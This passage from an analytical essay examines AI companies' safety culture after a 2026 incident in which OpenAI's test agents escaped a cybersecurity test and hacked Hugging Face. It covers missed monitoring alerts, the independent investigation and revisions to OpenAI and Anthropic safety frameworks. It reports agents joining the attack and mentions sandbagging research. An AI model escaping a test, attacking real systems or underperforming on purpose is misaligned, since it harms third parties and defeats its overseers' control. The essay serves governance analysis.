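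A decision about resources may also have contributed. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had concentrated it on internal coding work and not on research runs. The company says its current, wider system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says OpenAI is now investing "significantly more compute resources" in this monitoring, so closing the gap in coverage cost money. OpenAI has not said whether it left the gap to save computing power, because other work came first, or because nobody foresaw the need.

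OpenAI's remedies address authority more than resources. It plans to define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas during Columbia's last flight it fell on those who raised concerns.

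### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI's account of the missed warnings mentions no budget or deadline. The company says that the report concentrates on technical lessons and that OpenAI is reviewing its processes separately. The independent investigation could not supply this information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period for review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signals in May and the week before OpenAI discovered the breach. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope.

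Within those limits, the investigators had unusual access. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Columbia board had more freedom and could ask how the schedule had affected the people involved.

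METR quotes agents explaining why they joined the attack, but the record contains no employee's explanation of why the tests continued. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its staff.

MIT Technology Review asked on 31 August 2026 whether the hack pointed to cultural problems at OpenAI. According to Le Fil IA's French summary of the article, Mowshowitz argued that such a long series of failures implied a weak or absent safety culture. Kathleen Sutcliffe, an expert on organizational safety at Johns Hopkins University, was more cautious, but was concerned that OpenAI had not publicly examined its practices and culture. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety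 engineer, blames the company for sidelining "very basic engineering practices". All three may be right, but they are reasoning mostly from the outcome. Vaughan also did this at first, but changed her mind when she read NASA's rules.

Similar incidents at other companies also make a cause specific to OpenAI less certain. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and 凤凰网 adds Google. All four may have been under the same pressure. They may also have underestimated a new kind of model, which could have happened even on a generous schedule.

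### The Preparedness team and the August slowdown

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

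The Next Web offers two interpretations. The critical one is that no single team now sees every risk, and that the people who must object to a release work in the teams that want to ship it. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". The favorable interpretation is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems sooner and can fix them.

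NASA's experience supports parts of both. Doubts about the foam disappeared as summaries moved up the hierarchy, which is a reason to put risk specialists close to the work. But NASA's safety staff were already close to the work, and they stayed quiet partly because the programs they checked also paid for them. The authority to stop a release when product leaders object therefore matters most, and OpenAI has not made clear whether Jain or anyone under her has it.

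In early August, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. Axios reported later that month that the delay continued while OpenAI reviewed its safety practices. By the end of September, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网.

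The slowdown is evidence that OpenAI does not always put its schedule first. It resembles NASA's decisions to ground the shuttle over faulty wiring, where the danger was also clear. OpenAI had defined its threshold in advance, and it was under close public scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. The slowdown is weaker evidence of how staff handle an ambiguous alert on an ordinary working day, like the one on 27 June.

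### The missing archive

Many of the NASA documents that Vaughan used were routine engineering papers, written when there was no accident to explain. For OpenAI, the public has a few leaked emails, the company's own chronology, and accounts from people who resigned or spoke anonymously. These sources document the decisions at the top well, and OpenAI has confirmed that the review of GPT-4o was shortened. They also include two judgments of risk made before the July incident, in the employees' emails and the advice of 27 June. The emails show that some employees resisted the schedule, but any connection between the advice and the schedule is an inference.

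The records needed to test this connection probably exist. They would include the on-call team's messages from June, the test plans for successive models, and drafts of the safety reports that Robinson's team wrote. A researcher could use them to check whether results that would have delayed a release in 2023 became acceptable by 2026, and what reasons the testers gave at the time.

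## Competition and the rewriting of AI safety commitments

Congress and the White House set NASA's budget, its only source of money, whereas frontier AI developers depend on investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic filed to go public that October, and OpenAI has been preparing to do the same. The companies that build data centers have also made commitments they can pay for only if they grow fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. NASA's leaders took a similar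 risk when they promised Congress a flight rate before they had a shuttle.

The comparison fails on control, because Anthropic's seven co-founders will be able to outvote its public shareholders on most questions, and NASA's administrators had no such power over Congress. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through the founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A trust elects those directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Anthropic's leaders therefore have more control over whether to rush a release than NASA had over the shuttle's flight rate. But they still need new money, and controlling the votes doesn't let them force anyone to buy shares.

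Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that states have come to treat AI as a matter of national security and economic survival, which rewards speed. But some of the same governments have also begun to regulate it.

The influence of rivals on AI developers has no close counterpart in Vaughan's account of the shuttle. It is easiest to see in the developers' safety frameworks, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then require. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their frameworks how competitors' behavior affects their own commitments.

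### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. Under it, testers rated a model's risk from low to critical in areas such as hacking, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was rated medium or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scale with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a model that reaches High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must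 first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If people can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request.

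Critics read the clause as giving in to competition. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus told the reporters that competitive pressure, not safety, "really governs their decisions". But Goldman and Kahn overstate the change when they write that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if safeguards brought its risk score down to medium or below.

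The duty to announce an adjustment constrains the clause, but another passage in the same framework carries no such duty. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. Whenever it judges a model's safeguards, it has to take into account "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have released. A rival's careless release can therefore influence an ordinary safety review without any public notice. NASA's engineers compared O-ring damage with the damage on earlier flights, whereas OpenAI's reviewers can compare a model with other companies' models, so those companies' decisions can shift what the reviewers regard as acceptable.

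The 2025 revision also loosened two checks that might have exposed production pressure. In 2023 OpenAI had planned yearly safety drills, partly to test how well the company would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". The revision gave drills a lower priority, in favor of continuous attempts to break the company's own safeguards. OpenAI had also promised independent audits of its test results. Under the new text, it would bring in outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decided that a release needed deeper testing.

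One of OpenAI's stated reasons for the revision was that it could now improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". The company itself thus connects the pace of releases to a change in how its staff test models. This is a top-level decision changing working conditions, though that doesn't mean the automated tests are worse.

In other respects the new framework was stricter or clearer. It required a written report on the safeguards for any model that reached a threshold, and it added research areas, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training), but said he was "overall happy" to see the update.

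OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies downgrade risks just as their models come close to posing them. One safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

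### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic says the old commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

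Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the company's own plans in one column and, in another, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two columns can differ considerably. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

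Anthropic justifies rewriting its safety commitments by citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but every developer can make it, and if each expects the others to continue, none has a reason to stop.

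Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could revise the policy all along, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the revision a broken promise, but it also means that the original promise offered less protection than many readers thought.

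OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards after a rival's unsafe release. Under its new commitments on competitors, Anthropic, by contrast, aims to meet its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a set of public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

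Anthropic then revised the policy several times. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust that elects most of the company's board the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic does not mention restoring the unilateral promise in its summaries of the April and May changes. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

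### Learning or drift

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly designed, or because it has grown used to a danger. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. Their paper applies the normalization of deviance to AI companies and identifies four mechanisms behind it: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. Their examples are Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had used informal workarounds for minor faults for years, then faced a combination of faults that nobody had trained them to handle.

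Boeing is the most useful of the three cases for understanding AI developers because the pressure came from a competitor. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate, gradually gave it more authority, and let it depend on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data led the software to push the noses of two airliners down until they crashed. But Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company overrode their concerns. If so, the engineers' judgment had not changed, and the case fits Perrow's power-based explanation better than Vaughan's.

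The paper is more useful on normalization than on top-level decisions. Barkett and colleagues treat production pressure as a general condition of the AI industry and don't trace any particular judgment to a budget or deadline. They claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Their sources for this include a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and a 2014 book, both older than any of the safety frameworks. They acknowledge that their evidence is weak, because the resignations of safety researchers and the rewriting of policies are consistent with drift but also with companies "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

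Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on timing but leave it to future researchers. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. Drift should also produce more permissive wording and more entrenched clauses about competitors. Five changes at the two companies give a mixed result.

| Date | Change | Effect on the rules | What preceded it |
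|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three | A late round of tests that Anthropic thought better for the delay |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Allows for rivals' releases, adds reports on safeguards | More competitors, faster releases, a year's experience |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Ends the unilateral promise, adds risk reports | Expected behavior of rivals, thresholds that were hard to apply |
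| April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Strengthens outside review | No event named |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Stricter rules for training and testing | The July break-in and a new model's hacking ability |

The October 2024 change shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its deadline, decided that the extra time had improved them, and then doubled the interval between tests. A skeptic could say that Anthropic broke its rule and then loosened it because nothing had gone wrong. But hurried tests are often worse, and Anthropic itself disclosed the missed deadline.

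The February 2026 revision also fits both explanations. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. This was safety information and a good reason to redesign the thresholds. Anthropic's reason for ending the unilateral promise was competitive, but it concerned something the company expected rivals to do. Because that decision was based on a forecast, it is hard to classify using a test based on events before each revision.

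OpenAI's August measures are the clearest response to safety information. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July break-in and the hacking ability of its Astra model. The company accepted "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

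OpenAI changed its safety practices before it updated its written rules. If a model reached the Critical level for hacking, the company's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It continued some Astra training in August under new security requirements. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model had reached Critical, and it still linked to the 2025 framework. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the requirements it wrote that summer count as the safeguards the framework called for. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

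Tightening the rules after an accident also doesn't rule out drift, since NASA did the same after Challenger. Tightening them after only a warning would be stronger evidence against drift. Anthropic offers a modest example. As its threshold assessments became more subjective, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

Both companies acknowledge that competition is now a factor in their written rules, but these five changes don't show how much it mattered compared with what the companies had learned. Rivals release models so often that almost any revision will closely follow a competitive event, and companies choose which reasons to publish. A proper test would need more companies, a list of events drawn up in advance, and readers who rate each change as stricter or looser without knowing its date.

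### From a revised rule to a tester's judgment

A trickle-down effect also requires a change in how people judge risk, and none of these documents records one. They set out what reviewers must consider, but not what any reviewer concluded or would have concluded under the old text.

A revised definition is a likely place to find such an effect. Anthropic's version 3.0 set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the overall rate and said the substance of the policy had not significantly changed. But researchers might become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress, for instance if they lacked computing power. A tester could then use the same evidence to place a model above the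 threshold on one reading and below it on the other.

OpenAI's passage on rivals' releases could have a similar effect. The company has promised to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Those records would show whether reviewers had ever accepted weaker safeguards because a competitor's were even weaker.

### Remedies above the single company

The Columbia board could take its demands to Congress and the White House. No single body sets the AI industry's goals and budgets, so the proposed remedies are meant to bind several companies at once.

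The White House obtained voluntary commitments in the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies will also pay the people who examine them, as NASA's programs did. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who are funded from other sources, can gain access without a developer's cooperation, and can publish their findings.

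State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 13 minutes. California has required published frameworks since January 2026. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws. Requiring a company to publish a framework doesn't by itself make the framework strict, and a company that has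 weakened its commitments can meet them more easily.

Legal duties can still lead a company to cover a risk it had dropped. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its obligations under Californian and European rules. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its own safety framework a year earlier.

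Unlike audits and disclosure, a shared limit on AI capabilities might remove the reason both companies gave for making their promises depend on rivals. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that they left open where the first limit would lie. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick.

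Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. The plan would also need every serious competitor to join and a way to check their figures. In its February policy, Anthropic had written that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments were good enough.
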